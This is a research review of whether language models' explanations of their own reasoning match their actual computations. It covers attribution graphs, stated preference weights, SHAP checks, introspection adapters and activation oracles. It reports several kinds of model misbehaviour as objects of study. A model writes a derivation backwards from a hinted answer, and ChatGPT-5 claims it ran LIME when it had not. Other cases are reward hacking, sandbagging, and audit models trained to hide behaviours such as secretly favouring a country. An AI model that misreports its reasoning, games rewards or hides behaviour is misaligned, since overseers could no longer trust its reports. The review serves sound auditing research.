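The researchers first trained a replacement model that approximates the original with more interpretable parts. It replaces the neurons in the feed-forward layers with 30 million rarely active features, which people label in the same way as those of a sparse autoencoder. For each prompt, the researchers add error nodes to supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. They copy the attention weights from the original model and hold them fixed, rather than replacing the attention layers.

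In an attribution graph for a prompt, the nodes are these features and the edges show how strongly one feature affects another or the output. The researchers remove the nodes and edges that contribute little, and group features with related meanings by hand. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has a path from Dallas to Texas, and the Texas and "capital" features together lead to Austin. The graph also has a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

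The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers test it by changing the features' activity in the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is the same kind of evidence that activation patching provides, and it is much stronger than the graph alone.

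### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues used this method to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph has two main parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, using features that respond to adding something near 36 to something near 60. The other determines the last digit, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. Neither path is enough by itself, but together they determine the answer. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, for example, only 95 ends in 5.

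When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The first step partly matches what happened, since one path did combine the 6 and the 9. But the description leaves out the estimate, and neither path carries a 1.

Claude's explanation is plausible but inaccurate. An outsider who had never seen the graph would also guess, wrongly, that Claude carried the 1. Claude might carry the 1 if it wrote out the sum step by step before answering, in which case its description would be accurate for written sums but wrong for this one.

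A reader could not have found the mistake from the explanation, because the method it describes is coherent and gives the right answer. In other cases, a reader can see that the explanation leaves something out. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and then uses the correct value, 13, in a later step without comment.

### A calculation worked backwards

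In another example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to do a calculation that involved multiplying a cosine by 5, and the prompt included a hint that the answer was 4. The model could not compute the cosine unaided, but it wrote a derivation that gave the cosine as 0.8 and arrived at 4.

A hint test would show that the answer agreed with the hint, but not how the hint entered the calculation. The model might have guessed 0.8 and reached 4 by coincidence, or it might have ignored its own derivation at the end and copied the suggested answer. According to Barez and colleagues, the graph supports a third explanation, in which the model started from the suggested answer of 4, divided by 5 to get the intermediate value of 0.8, and wrote the steps in the opposite order.

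This example is relevant to the dispute about omitted hints. Multiplying 0.8 by 5 gives 4, so the written 0.8 could help produce the answer, and a test of the indirect effect might find that the chain of thought affects the answer. The derivation would still mislead readers, who would assume that the 0.8 came from calculating the cosine.

### How much the graphs leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The two sums therefore show that an explanation can describe the wrong method, but not how often this happens.

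The graphs leave out several parts of the computation by design. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, and because the attention weights are fixed, a graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. Researchers then simplify the graph further by pruning and grouping, partly on their own judgement. Tests on the original model don't fully make up for this, because the technique for changing features guarantees some of the agreement with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output, such as the switch from Austin to Sacramento.

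Tracing each response by hand is also slow. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) try to detect unfaithful reasoning automatically. They estimate which words the activations are pushing the model towards at each layer and at each stage of the chain of thought. They then train a simple classifier on these estimates to tell apart chains that a benchmark labels faithful and unfaithful. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of chain) was about 0.75 for one Qwen model and 0.74 for one Llama model, where guessing would give 0.5. A language model that read only the text of the Qwen model's chains averaged about 0.58.

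The activations thus contain evidence about faithfulness that the judge did not get from the text. But the classifier still misclassifies about a quarter of the chains, and unlike an attribution graph, it doesn't identify the method the model used instead.

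## Preference weights that a model is asked to state

A model's report of its preferences is easier to check than its account of how it did a sum. Researchers had to trace Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations to find that it had wrongly described how it added 36 and 59. To check stated preferences, researchers can estimate from a model's choices how much each feature of an option counts, then compare the estimates with the weights the model states. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) did this with preferences that the researchers had given the models.

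The researchers invented 100 agents and gave each one a type of purchase. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two flats, and Thor between two refrigerators. An agent's options always differed on the same five attributes. For each agent, the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, where a negative weight means that the agent prefers less of it. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, on 50 choices by each agent, or 5,000 in total. The training examples included the options and the choice but never the weights.

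### One choice between two flats

An agent's choice follows from a weighted sum. Each attribute value v(i) is first put on a common scale, here from 0 for the lowest value to 1 for the highest, and the agent picks the option with the larger total:

score = sum over i of w(i) × v(i)

Suppose Macbeth has the weights in the second column.

| Attribute | Weight | Flat A | Flat B | A's points | B's points |
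|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −60 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −54 | −24 |
| Ceiling height | 20 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 10 | 14 |
| Natural light | 80 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 24 | 48 |
| Quiet | −10 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −8 | −2 |
| Walkability | 50 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | | | | −8 | 61 |

Macbeth picks B, although many buyers would prefer the larger and quieter flat. The model sees only that he picked B, and has to infer his preferences from 50 such choices. Doubling all five weights would not change any choice, so the model can learn only their relative sizes from the examples.

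After fine-tuning, each model made 50 new choices per agent. Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights it was using with a logistic regression,

log-odds of choosing A = b(0) + b(1)d(1) + … + b(5)d(5)

where d(i) is A's value on attribute i minus B's. In the example, d for natural light is −0.3. If the model usually takes the brighter flat even when it is worse in other ways, the regression gives natural light a large coefficient.

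In separate conversations, the researchers showed the model two options and asked it to report, on a scale from −100 to 100, how heavily it had weighted each attribute, without stating its decision. They averaged ten reports for each agent.

### How accurate the stated weights were

The table shows correlations, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
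|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and weights used | .84 | .87 |
| Weights used and weights stated | .54 | .50 |
| Weights used and weights stated by the model before fine-tuning | .10 | −.01 |
| Weights used and weights stated, after training on correct reports | .74 | .75 |
| Unplanted preferences: weights used and weights stated | .46 | .40 |
| Unplanted preferences, after training on correct reports | .71 | .70 |

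The models had learned the planted preferences well and could report them moderately well. For the fourth row, the researchers fine-tuned the models again on examples of correct reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation found in people is about .80.

Reports about single attributes are still unreliable at a correlation of .54. If GPT-4o states a weight one standard deviation above average, the best estimate of the weight it uses is only 0.54 standard deviations above average, with a typical error of √(1 − 0.54²), or 0.84. The planted weights have a standard deviation of about 58 points, so the estimate is 31 points, give or take 49, and the weight it uses could easily be negative. At a correlation of .74, the estimate is 43 points, give or take 39. If the stated weights and the weights used both roughly follow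 a bell curve around zero, the stated weight has the right sign about 68% of the time at .54 and 77% at .74, compared with 50% for guessing.

Fifty choices give only a rough estimate of five weights, and errors in that estimate lower the correlation. Averaging ten reports probably raises the correlation, so a single report would be less accurate.

### What the controls exclude

The weights were random, so common sense was little help in guessing them. The weights that the untrained models stated were indeed nearly unrelated to those that the fine-tuned models used. The fine-tuned models also couldn't infer their preferences by rereading their choices, because they made choices and stated weights in separate conversations.

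But the untrained models never saw the 5,000 examples, so they are not equally informed outsiders. Anyone who had the examples could estimate the weights with the same kind of regression. The result therefore doesn't establish privileged access in the strict sense.

Accurate reports of preference weights also don't show that the models observed their own decisions. After training on many examples of Macbeth choosing bright, small flats, a model may have stored the fact that Macbeth likes light and dislikes space, and could repeat it when asked, much as it could describe the tastes of a character in a novel. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may have taught the models to state the right weights without introspecting, and they did not test for introspection. The same question arises for fine-tuned models that report broader tendencies, such as a liking for risk. Some researchers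 also hold that introspection requires a second-order computation, one that takes the model's own processing as its input, and accurate weights alone cannot establish that.

One partial test would use the attributes whose weights fine-tuning did not fully instill. If the planted weight for natural light was 80 but the model's choices imply 40, a report based on its decisions should be closer to 40, while one based on a separate memory of Macbeth's tastes might be closer to 80.

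Plunkett and colleagues' description of the weights as "internal processes" is open to question, because they measured the weights from choices and never examined activations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) groups the experiment with studies of whether models can describe their output distributions rather than their internal mechanisms.

### Transfer to preferences nobody planted

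For the last two rows of the table, the models chose on behalf of 100 agents who had not appeared in the fine-tuning. Training on correct reports about planted weights also improved the models' reports about these native preferences, so they had not just memorised the right answers for particular agents.

The models may still have learned which sign to use on the scale rather than anything about their own decisions. The prompt asks how heavily the model weighted each attribute, on a scale that includes negative numbers. Suppose a model that prefers quiet vacuum cleaners states 70 for noise level, meaning that noise matters a lot. The regression gives noise a negative weight, so the report counts as badly wrong. Correct examples would teach the model to write −70, which would improve its reports about every later agent without any new information about its decisions. Counting the sign errors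 among the corrected errors would show how much of the gain this explains.

The reports could also have come from common sense, as before, because the new preferences were not random. An outsider would guess that a model choosing a vacuum cleaner prefers more suction and less noise. The .71 and .70 would be stronger evidence of privileged access if another model with the same training in how to report predicted these weights less accurately.

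### Naming the attribute that mattered most

Regression can recover weights from a model that has had no special training. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, a weighted sum of each applicant's attributes accounted for 90% of the variance in Gemini 2.0's scores. The researchers assigned the attributes at random, so the coefficients can be read as causal effects.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compared such weights with models' stated reasons. Four models, each with and without extended reasoning, chose between two drugs, policies or software products. Each option had four attributes, each low, medium or high, and neither option was better on all four. The model gave its choice and named the most important attribute.

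A regression fitted to 400 problems correctly predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on 100 new ones. Each attribute's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the options on that attribute. The attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice is the fitted driver, and the models named it 61.0% of the time. This rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano without extended reasoning on software problems to 85% for GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning on policy problems.

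The 61.0% understates how well the reports fit the choices. In the roughly 20% of cases where the regression predicted the wrong choice, the attribute it identifies as the driver favours the option that the model rejected. A model explaining its actual choice is unlikely to name that attribute. If all of these cases are mismatches, the agreement in the other cases is 61.0/80.4, or about 76%.

Some of the remaining mismatches are near-ties. Freedman and Toni compared the attribute the model named with the one that contributed most to the choice it had actually made. These differed in 42% of cases in the quarter where the top two contributions were closest, and in 11% of cases in the quarter where those contributions were furthest apart.

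Ties can't explain every mismatch, though. In three of the settings, the researchers took 314 cases where the stated and fitted drivers differed and removed one or the other from the prompt. Removing the fitted driver changed the choice in 59% of cases, and removing the stated driver changed it in 36%. The stated attribute often mattered, but the regression was better at identifying the one that mattered more. Models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, so their reports were sensible, but an outsider's reports would have been sensible too.

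### SHAP values and loan applications

Regression coefficients describe a model well only if its output is close to a weighted sum. SHAP, a widely used method based on an idea from game theory, does not assume this. It divides the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the features of a single input. The software adds the features one at a time, filling in those not yet added with typical values, and records how much each one changes the output f. The SHAP value of feature i is the average change over the possible orders:

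SHAP(i) = average over orders of [ f(i and the features before it) − f(the features before it) ]

Suppose a model predicts a 70% chance that a typical applicant will repay. If we fill in only one applicant's high income, the prediction is 80%. If we fill in only her high debt, it is 60%, and if we fill in both, it is 75%. Adding income first gives +10 points for income and −5 for debt. Adding debt first gives −10 for debt and +15 for income. Each feature's SHAP value is its average over the two orders, which is +12.5 for income and −7.5 for debt. These add up to the 5-point difference between her prediction and the 70% baseline.

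In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) used SHAP to check three small open models that estimated whether borrowers would repay. The 21 features can be ordered in far too many ways to try them all, so the software sampled four orders per application. This still took about 440 model calls for each of 250 applications. The researchers also asked each model whether a given feature would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all.

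The detailed comparison of the answers with SHAP values covered two features. For the loan's sub-grade, a credit rating from A1 to G5, the direction each model stated matched its SHAP values. All three models also stated that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely. This matched the SHAP values for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, but in Gemma-2-9B a high ratio raised the estimated chance of repayment.

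According to the paper's abstract, the models' explanations often fail to match SHAP, but only one in six is a mismatch in this comparison. That mismatch is still more informative than the matches, which an outsider could have guessed, because Gemma's report followed common sense even though its behaviour departed from it.

The question was also about loans in general and did not mention Gemma's own estimates, so Gemma may have answered it sensibly without describing how it made those estimates. The SHAP values may also be misleading, because they are computed by filling in features one at a time. A loan's grade is the letter in its sub-grade, so this creates impossible applications, such as a grade A loan with sub-grade F3, and a model may not treat these as it treats real ones.

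### Removing the features with the highest stated scores

Entity resolution is the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as whether listings for a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750 refer to the same camera. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1-8B to score how much each part of the records contributed to the decision. They then removed the highest-scoring parts, from the top 10% up to the top 90%, and plotted accuracy at each step. If the scores identify what the model relied on, accuracy collapses early and the area under the curve is small.

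When whole fields were scored, the area was between 0.15 and 0.32 for the models' own scores and below 0.1 for methods that find important parts by changing the records and rerunning the model. These methods have an advantage because their edits are much like the ones the test uses. But the models' own scores also changed with the wording of the request. Rankings from different prompts had a rank correlation of about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5 and often between 0 and 0.5 for the other two models. A weight that changes this much with the prompt can't be an accurate report of one fixed decision process.

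The models did somewhat better at counterfactual claims. When they proposed a change to a field that would reverse their decision, the change worked 63% to 81% of the time.

Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had calculated their scores. ChatGPT-5 usually answered that it had used LIME, a method that hides random parts of an input many times and fits a linear model to the results, and it gave the formulas. It had not run LIME, and several of its replies described the numbers as placeholders. Claude described a simple comparison of fields and stated that it had not run LIME. Llama's explanation changed from one record to the next.

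### The evidence behind an answer and behind its explanation

Models usually explain their answers in prose, without numerical scores. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations by measuring how much each word of a question influenced the answer and how much it influenced the explanation written afterwards. They ranked the words by each kind of influence and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

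For Llama-3.1-8B on one set of commonsense questions, the average correlation was .18 when the researchers measured influence with LIME and .42 with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one. They also sampled five explanations per question and ranked them by how well each matched the answer. The two methods picked the same best explanation about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance with five options.

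The team then trained the model to prefer the best-matching explanation over the worst. With LIME, the average correlation rose from .18 to .21, and the model's accuracy barely changed. The gain largely disappeared when they used a different method to measure the correlation. Admoni and colleagues argue that each method captures a different notion of importance. If so, a gain on one method is weak evidence that explanations have become more faithful in general.

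A high correlation would not be enough either, because an explanation can use the right words and still describe the wrong method, as happened when Claude explained how it did addition.

### Why the results differ between tasks

Results vary partly because of how influence is measured. A regression coefficient summarises many choices, a SHAP value applies to one input, and a removal test may damage the text. If two methods disagree about what influenced an answer, a model's report cannot match both. The form of the report also matters, since stating the direction of an effect is much easier than stating its size.

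The task also determines whether there is an accurate set of weights to report. Plunkett and colleagues trained their models on choices that followed a weighted sum exactly. In entity resolution, different product model numbers may be enough to show that two records don't match, whatever the other fields contain. If the model numbers are the same, the price may decide the answer, so no single weight for price describes both cases.

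Results can vary even when the model and the method stay the same. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025) had Gemma-2-9B read news articles and predict whether each of 14 economic variables would rise or fall. The model also divided 100 points among the economic topics it identified as relevant. These points correlated significantly with the contributions of sparse autoencoder features for the same topics for 10 of the 14 variables. The three-month Treasury bill rate was among the four exceptions. The abstract calls the overall result a stark disconnect, though the paper also describes the partial agreement as remarkable. Results also vary between models. In *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (2025), some models' stated rankings of features clearly agreed with the effect of leaving those features out, while other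 models' rankings were unrelated to it.

Whether preferences are planted or native seems to affect how accurately a model reports them less than one might expect. Before GPT-4o was trained on correct reports, its stated weights correlated at .54 with planted preferences and .46 with native ones, using the same question and the same kind of regression. But the two figures need to be interpreted differently, because common sense could have produced much of the .46 but very little of the .54.

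## Models trained to describe their own behaviour and internals

GPT-4o stated its preference weights more accurately after Plunkett and colleagues trained it on correct reports derived from its choices. Experiments on a model's activations can also supply correct answers for training. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, researchers used the results of such experiments to train models to describe what a feature responds to, predict how patching an activation would change the output, and predict whether removing a hint from the prompt would change the answer.

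Let q be a question about a target model M, and let T(M, q) be the answer that an experiment on M gives. The researchers fine-tuned another model, the explainer, to minimise

loss = − average over q of log p(T(M, q) | q)

where p is the probability that the explainer gives to the experiment's answer. If that probability is 0.5, the question adds 0.69 to the sum before averaging, and if it is 0.9, the question adds 0.11. The explainer therefore learns to agree with the experiment, including wherever the experiment is wrong.

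To test for privileged access, the team compared explainers that started as copies of the target model with explainers that started as other models. They acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense, because they trained only the explainer and kept the target fixed. Success shows that a modified copy can describe the original, but not that the original can describe itself or that the copy can describe what it computes after its own training.

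### Describing features

In the first task, the target was Llama-3.1-8B, and the correct answers came from a public collection of labels for its sparse autoencoder features. A feature's direction replaced a word's vector in the explainer's input, and the explainer had to describe the texts that activate the feature. If the explainer's vectors had a different number of dimensions from the target's, a learned matrix converted the direction to fit the explainer.

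A language model scored how well each description matched the label of a feature that the explainer had not seen. The researchers also had the explainer describe whole activations, which have no labels. For these, a second language model used the description to predict how strongly the vector would be present at each word of a text, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the true values. Both scores are multiplied by 100.

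| Explainer | Match with feature labels | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy of the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, conversion matrix trained beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

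The copy did better than Qwen and the much larger Llama 70B model, but Llama-3-8B, an earlier model from the same family, did just as well as the copy. Performance seems to depend on how closely the explainer's activations resemble the target's, as the researchers suggest. Training the 70B model's conversion matrix beforehand improved both its scores considerably, which supports this explanation. Part of the copy's advantage may therefore be that it receives vectors in a format it can already process. A different model with a better conversion might do as well, so this is weak evidence of privileged access in the strict sense.

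The copy also needed fewer examples to learn. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% of its final score for matching labels, while Qwen reached 35% of its own lower final score.

The labels used as the answer key contained many errors. A person examined 100 descriptions that had scored zero and attributed more than 40% of the zeros to poor labels and just over a quarter to the explainer. One feature was active on phrases such as "rather than", but its label mentioned technical terms about computation. The explainer correctly described the feature as active on phrases that express a contrast, and scored zero. Such errors can be found only by going back to the texts that activate the feature. The correlation score does this automatically, and by that measure the copy's descriptions were slightly better than the labels it had learned from (45.1 against 43.3).

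### Predicting the effect of an intervention

The other two tasks used Qwen3-8B as the target. In the patching task, the researchers ran Qwen on a phrase such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the next word would change and what it would become. In the hint task, they added a line such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question, and the explainer had to predict what Qwen would answer without the hint. In both sets of examples, the intervention changed the output about half the time. The table shows how often the whole prediction was right.

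| Explainer | Patching | Removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Untrained Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint questions. This agrees with the hint tests in which models often failed to acknowledge hints that had changed their answers.

The 25-point gap between the trained models on the hint task cannot come from vector formats, because the task involves only text. But it could come from a difference in knowledge. A copy of Qwen has roughly the same knowledge as Qwen, so it can answer the question without the hint and will often reach the answer Qwen would give, whereas Llama may reach a different one. The copy would then be redoing the calculation without access to how the hint had affected Qwen's original answer. One could test this by comparing the explainers only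 on questions that Qwen and Llama answer identically without a hint. If the gap remained, a difference in knowledge could not explain it.

A tester can easily check predictions of this kind without an answer key by removing the hint and running the model again. If there are too many to check, the tester can estimate the error rate from a random sample. The researchers expect trained descriptions to save time, but write that in high-stakes uses the descriptions must always be validated with more rigorous methods.

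Pres and colleagues generalise this kind of check by treating a self-description as accurate if it is consistent with what the model does on other inputs. If a model claims that it would refuse one request but not another, a tester can send both requests. Training can remove a mismatch by changing either the description or the behaviour. Suppose a lender's model claims to ignore religion but approves some faiths more often. Developers could train it to report the preference or to lose it, and either change would improve its consistency score equally. A model that openly described its preference would score perfectly, so the score does not measure whether the behaviour is acceptable.

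### Training models to admit a cue

A model can also learn to mention a cue in the chain of thought itself. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) studies reward hacking, in which a model trained by reinforcement learning earns a high reward through a strategy its developers did not intend. The researchers first fine-tuned a model to acknowledge the influence of cues that point to wrong answers, such as a Stanford professor's opinion. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on questions where other cues, absent from the fine-tuning, marked the wrong answers that would earn a high reward.

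*Beyond the Black Box* (Siegel, 2025), an article for the company Scale AI, reports that the method raised the rate at which models admitted their shortcuts from 11% to 94%. The increase came even though the later training rewarded models for using the cues. Siegel and Turpin say the method helps people who read the reasoning detect when a model has used a cue, though it isn't meant to stop models from using them.

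Testers also need to report the rate of false admissions alongside a high admission rate. Suppose a tester adds a cue to 1,000 questions and it changes 500 answers. A model that has learned to write "I followed the cue" every time will admit all 500 changes, but it will also make 500 false admissions. The tester can detect these only by including the questions where the cue made no difference.

The cues were also sentences in the prompt, so a model could learn to look for a suspicious sentence and mention it. That skill may not transfer to influences the prompt doesn't state, such as the order of two answers or the ethnicity a name suggests. Researchers could test this by applying the same fine-tuning and then measuring the verbalization rate on pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name.

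### Tendencies acquired in fine-tuning

Betley and co-authors (2025) asked whether models could describe their general tendencies, such as a liking for risk, rather than a single answer or activation. They fine-tuned models on examples that showed a behaviour without describing it, and the models could sometimes describe it when asked. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this ability unreliable in models not trained to describe themselves. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) cites a study by Wang and co-authors which found that the ability is severely limited when the behaviour appears only after a narrow trigger.

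Wang and co-authors also offer an explanation, arguing that fine-tuning with LoRA acts like adding a constant steering vector to the activations. A vector that makes a model choose risky investments will also be present when the model answers questions about itself, and may push the model towards calling itself a risk-taker. The self-report would be true, but as another effect of the vector, it would not require the model to have any record of its choices.

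### Introspection adapters

Shenoy and colleagues tried to make these reports more reliable. They took a base model M, in most experiments Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and made several hundred fine-tuned versions of it, each with a known behaviour. One version mentioned tidal pools in any context, another always chose the cheapest home, and another played down fire risks. If Δ(i) is the change in weights that produced behaviour i, the researchers then trained a single further change A, the introspection adapter, to minimise

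− average of log p(correct description of behaviour i | question), computed by M + Δ(i) + A

The questions were general, such as whether the model does anything unusual on certain prompts. Since A is the same for every version and the questions don't reveal the behaviour, the model can describe it correctly only if Δ(i) affects its answer. In a second stage, the researchers trained the adapter on pairs of descriptions to prefer accurate ones to invented ones.

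Behaviours that researchers implant may be unusually easy to detect. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that narrow fine-tuning leaves strong biases in a model's activations, which simple tools can detect from the activations on the first few tokens of random text. Shenoy and colleagues therefore mixed ordinary chat into much of the training data and removed explicit mentions of some behaviours. These precautions reduce the problem, but a tendency acquired gradually from varied data might still leave a fainter trace.

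Their main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models. Each has one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as secretly favouring a country's interests, and was trained not to disclose it. An AI agent questioned each model using one auditing tool, then made ten guesses about the behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best earlier tool that used the model's internals. Without the agent, the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

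Both measures overstate how much the adapter would help an auditor who doesn't know the behaviour, because the adapter often invents behaviours and the auditor can't tell which description is correct. Shenoy and colleagues report a high rate of false positives, especially on the base model, where many of the reports described behaviours from the adapter's training set.

False positives can weaken a report of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests). The adapter mentioned some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of its responses on two sandbagging models that ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify reliably, and in 15.8% of its responses on AuditBench models without that behaviour. If one model in ten sandbags and these rates hold for all models, a single response that mentions sandbagging has only a 19% chance of coming from a sandbagger. Comparing rates over many responses from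 each model would be more informative, but it requires a set of models known not to sandbag.

The reports can also be true but incomplete. One test model had learned 52 behaviours that exploit biases in a reward model, a model that scores answers during training. Across 100 questions, the test model reported 16 of these behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. But it never reported their common aim of getting high scores from the reward model.

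For skews like those in hiring and lending, the adapter would have to report tendencies that were already in the base model when the adapter was trained. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench behaviours. When a behaviour was added after the adapter was trained, the adapter described it in 22% or 26% of responses. When the behaviour was in the base model throughout that training, the rates were 8% and 10%, compared with zero when the researchers questioned the models without an adapter. Some of the ability therefore transfers, but most reports about such a model would be wrong or uninformative.

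Very small adapters also worked. On Qwen3-14B, adding one constant vector at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the information was already accessible in the model and the adapter only drew it out. They leave open whether the reports involve introspection in the strict sense.

### Behaviours that adapters miss or invent

Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the adapter on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. They asked each model 100 questions five times and counted a question as a hit if any of its five responses described the behaviour. Like Zaman and Srivastava's test with repeated samples, this measure is lenient because extra attempts can only raise the hit rate.

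The adapter's hit rate ranged from 1.00, for a model that inserted French phrases when the prompt contained some French, to 0.00, for a model that answered entirely in French after a special marker. For the second model, at least 99% of the adapter's responses confidently described some other behaviour. In general, the adapter seldom gave a vague or ordinary answer when it missed a behaviour.

Even the hit rates of 1.00 for two behaviours are doubtful, because both behaviours seem to have been in the adapter's own training set. Kutsyk and Zieliński could not confirm this, but the adapter may simply have recognised behaviours whose descriptions it had learned. On the other hand, Shenoy and colleagues had found that larger models gave better results, and this test used a model with 14 billion parameters instead of 70 billion.

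Kutsyk and Zieliński propose a separate adapter for each model under audit, which they call SAR. It requires the data used to fine-tune the model. They subtract the model's average activation on ordinary prompts from its average on the fine-tuning prompts, which gives a direction v. They then train the adapter on general questions about the model's behaviour, with a penalty that pushes the activations h towards v:

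penalty = max(0, 0.2 − cosine of h and v)

Two other terms in the loss keep the responses in coherent English, so that the model describes the behaviour instead of performing it. SAR had an average hit rate of 0.66 and invented behaviours in 29% of responses, compared with 0.39 and 59% for the introspection adapter.

Someone with the fine-tuning data could read it and guess the behaviour, so a report from SAR is useful only if it adds something. In one test, a model that had learned to give false answers to trivia questions also gave false answers to other questions. An automated judge classified 420 of 500 SAR responses as describing this broader tendency. But across the settings they checked, human raters accepted only about 30% of the reports that the judge had classified as broad.

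A better test holds the data constant and varies how much the model has learned. Kutsyk and Zieliński saved the model that switches to French at five stages of its training. SAR's hit rate was at most 0.08 in the two early stages, when the model had hardly acquired the habit, and above 0.50 in the three later stages, when it had mostly or fully acquired it. If SAR had only repeated the content of the data, its reports should have been equally accurate at every stage. The test covers only one behaviour, but auditors could use it on others whenever a developer has kept earlier versions of a model.

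### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers free-form questions about another model's activations. In Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it examines. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. Let v be an activation from the target model and h the oracle's own activation at a placeholder. After an early layer, the software replaces h with

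h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

where |h| and |v| are the lengths of the vectors. The inserted vector thus has the same length as h, whichever layer or model v came from. The training set had about a million examples. Some asked about the instructions that the target had received or whether a statement was true, and a large share asked the oracle to predict the words just before or after the activation.

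Karvonen and colleagues then tested oracles on models with secrets. In a version of the game Taboo, each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a word, such as "moon", without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. In another test, a model followed hidden, encoded instructions, and the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the earlier method. However, the best method that did not use activations outperformed the oracle on one of the three kinds of secret.

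### Reading the state or reconstructing the text

An activation oracle trained to predict nearby words may answer a question by reconstructing the text around an activation and reasoning from that text. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) calls this text inversion. Suppose a model writes about modular arithmetic, then stops to reconsider. If the oracle answers that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic, it may have detected the uncertainty, or it may have recovered the words "modular arithmetic" and made a guess that anyone could make from the transcript.

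They designed tests in which the nearby text does not reveal the answer. In one, Qwen3-32B worked on a problem that was either complete or lacked a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in both versions, and gave the oracle the activations from those phrases. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified the missing fact, and it reported missing information in 59% of the cases where nothing was missing.

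This is good evidence that the oracle wasn't reading the difference between the two situations. But Qwen may not have represented the missing fact at those words, in which case the activations contained no readable difference. A probe trained on the same activations could have settled whether they did.

In another test, the team changed an earlier part of a chain of thought so that the model reconsidered for a different reason, but kept the words at the point of measurement the same. Whenever the oracle correctly updated its answer, it repeated a keyword from just before that point. The team also asked the oracle why a model was about to change course in ordinary chains of thought. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, and about half of those remained after the team discarded answers that a language model could give from the preceding text alone. Text inversion therefore explains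 many of the successes, though perhaps not all.

An oracle can also answer from facts it learned in training. The team asked whether Qwen was hiding information about politically sensitive events in China. The oracle was made from Qwen and had learned the same facts, and it sometimes revealed more when given no activations. Any user can easily check for this by running the oracle without activations. If the answer stays the same, the activations did not produce it.

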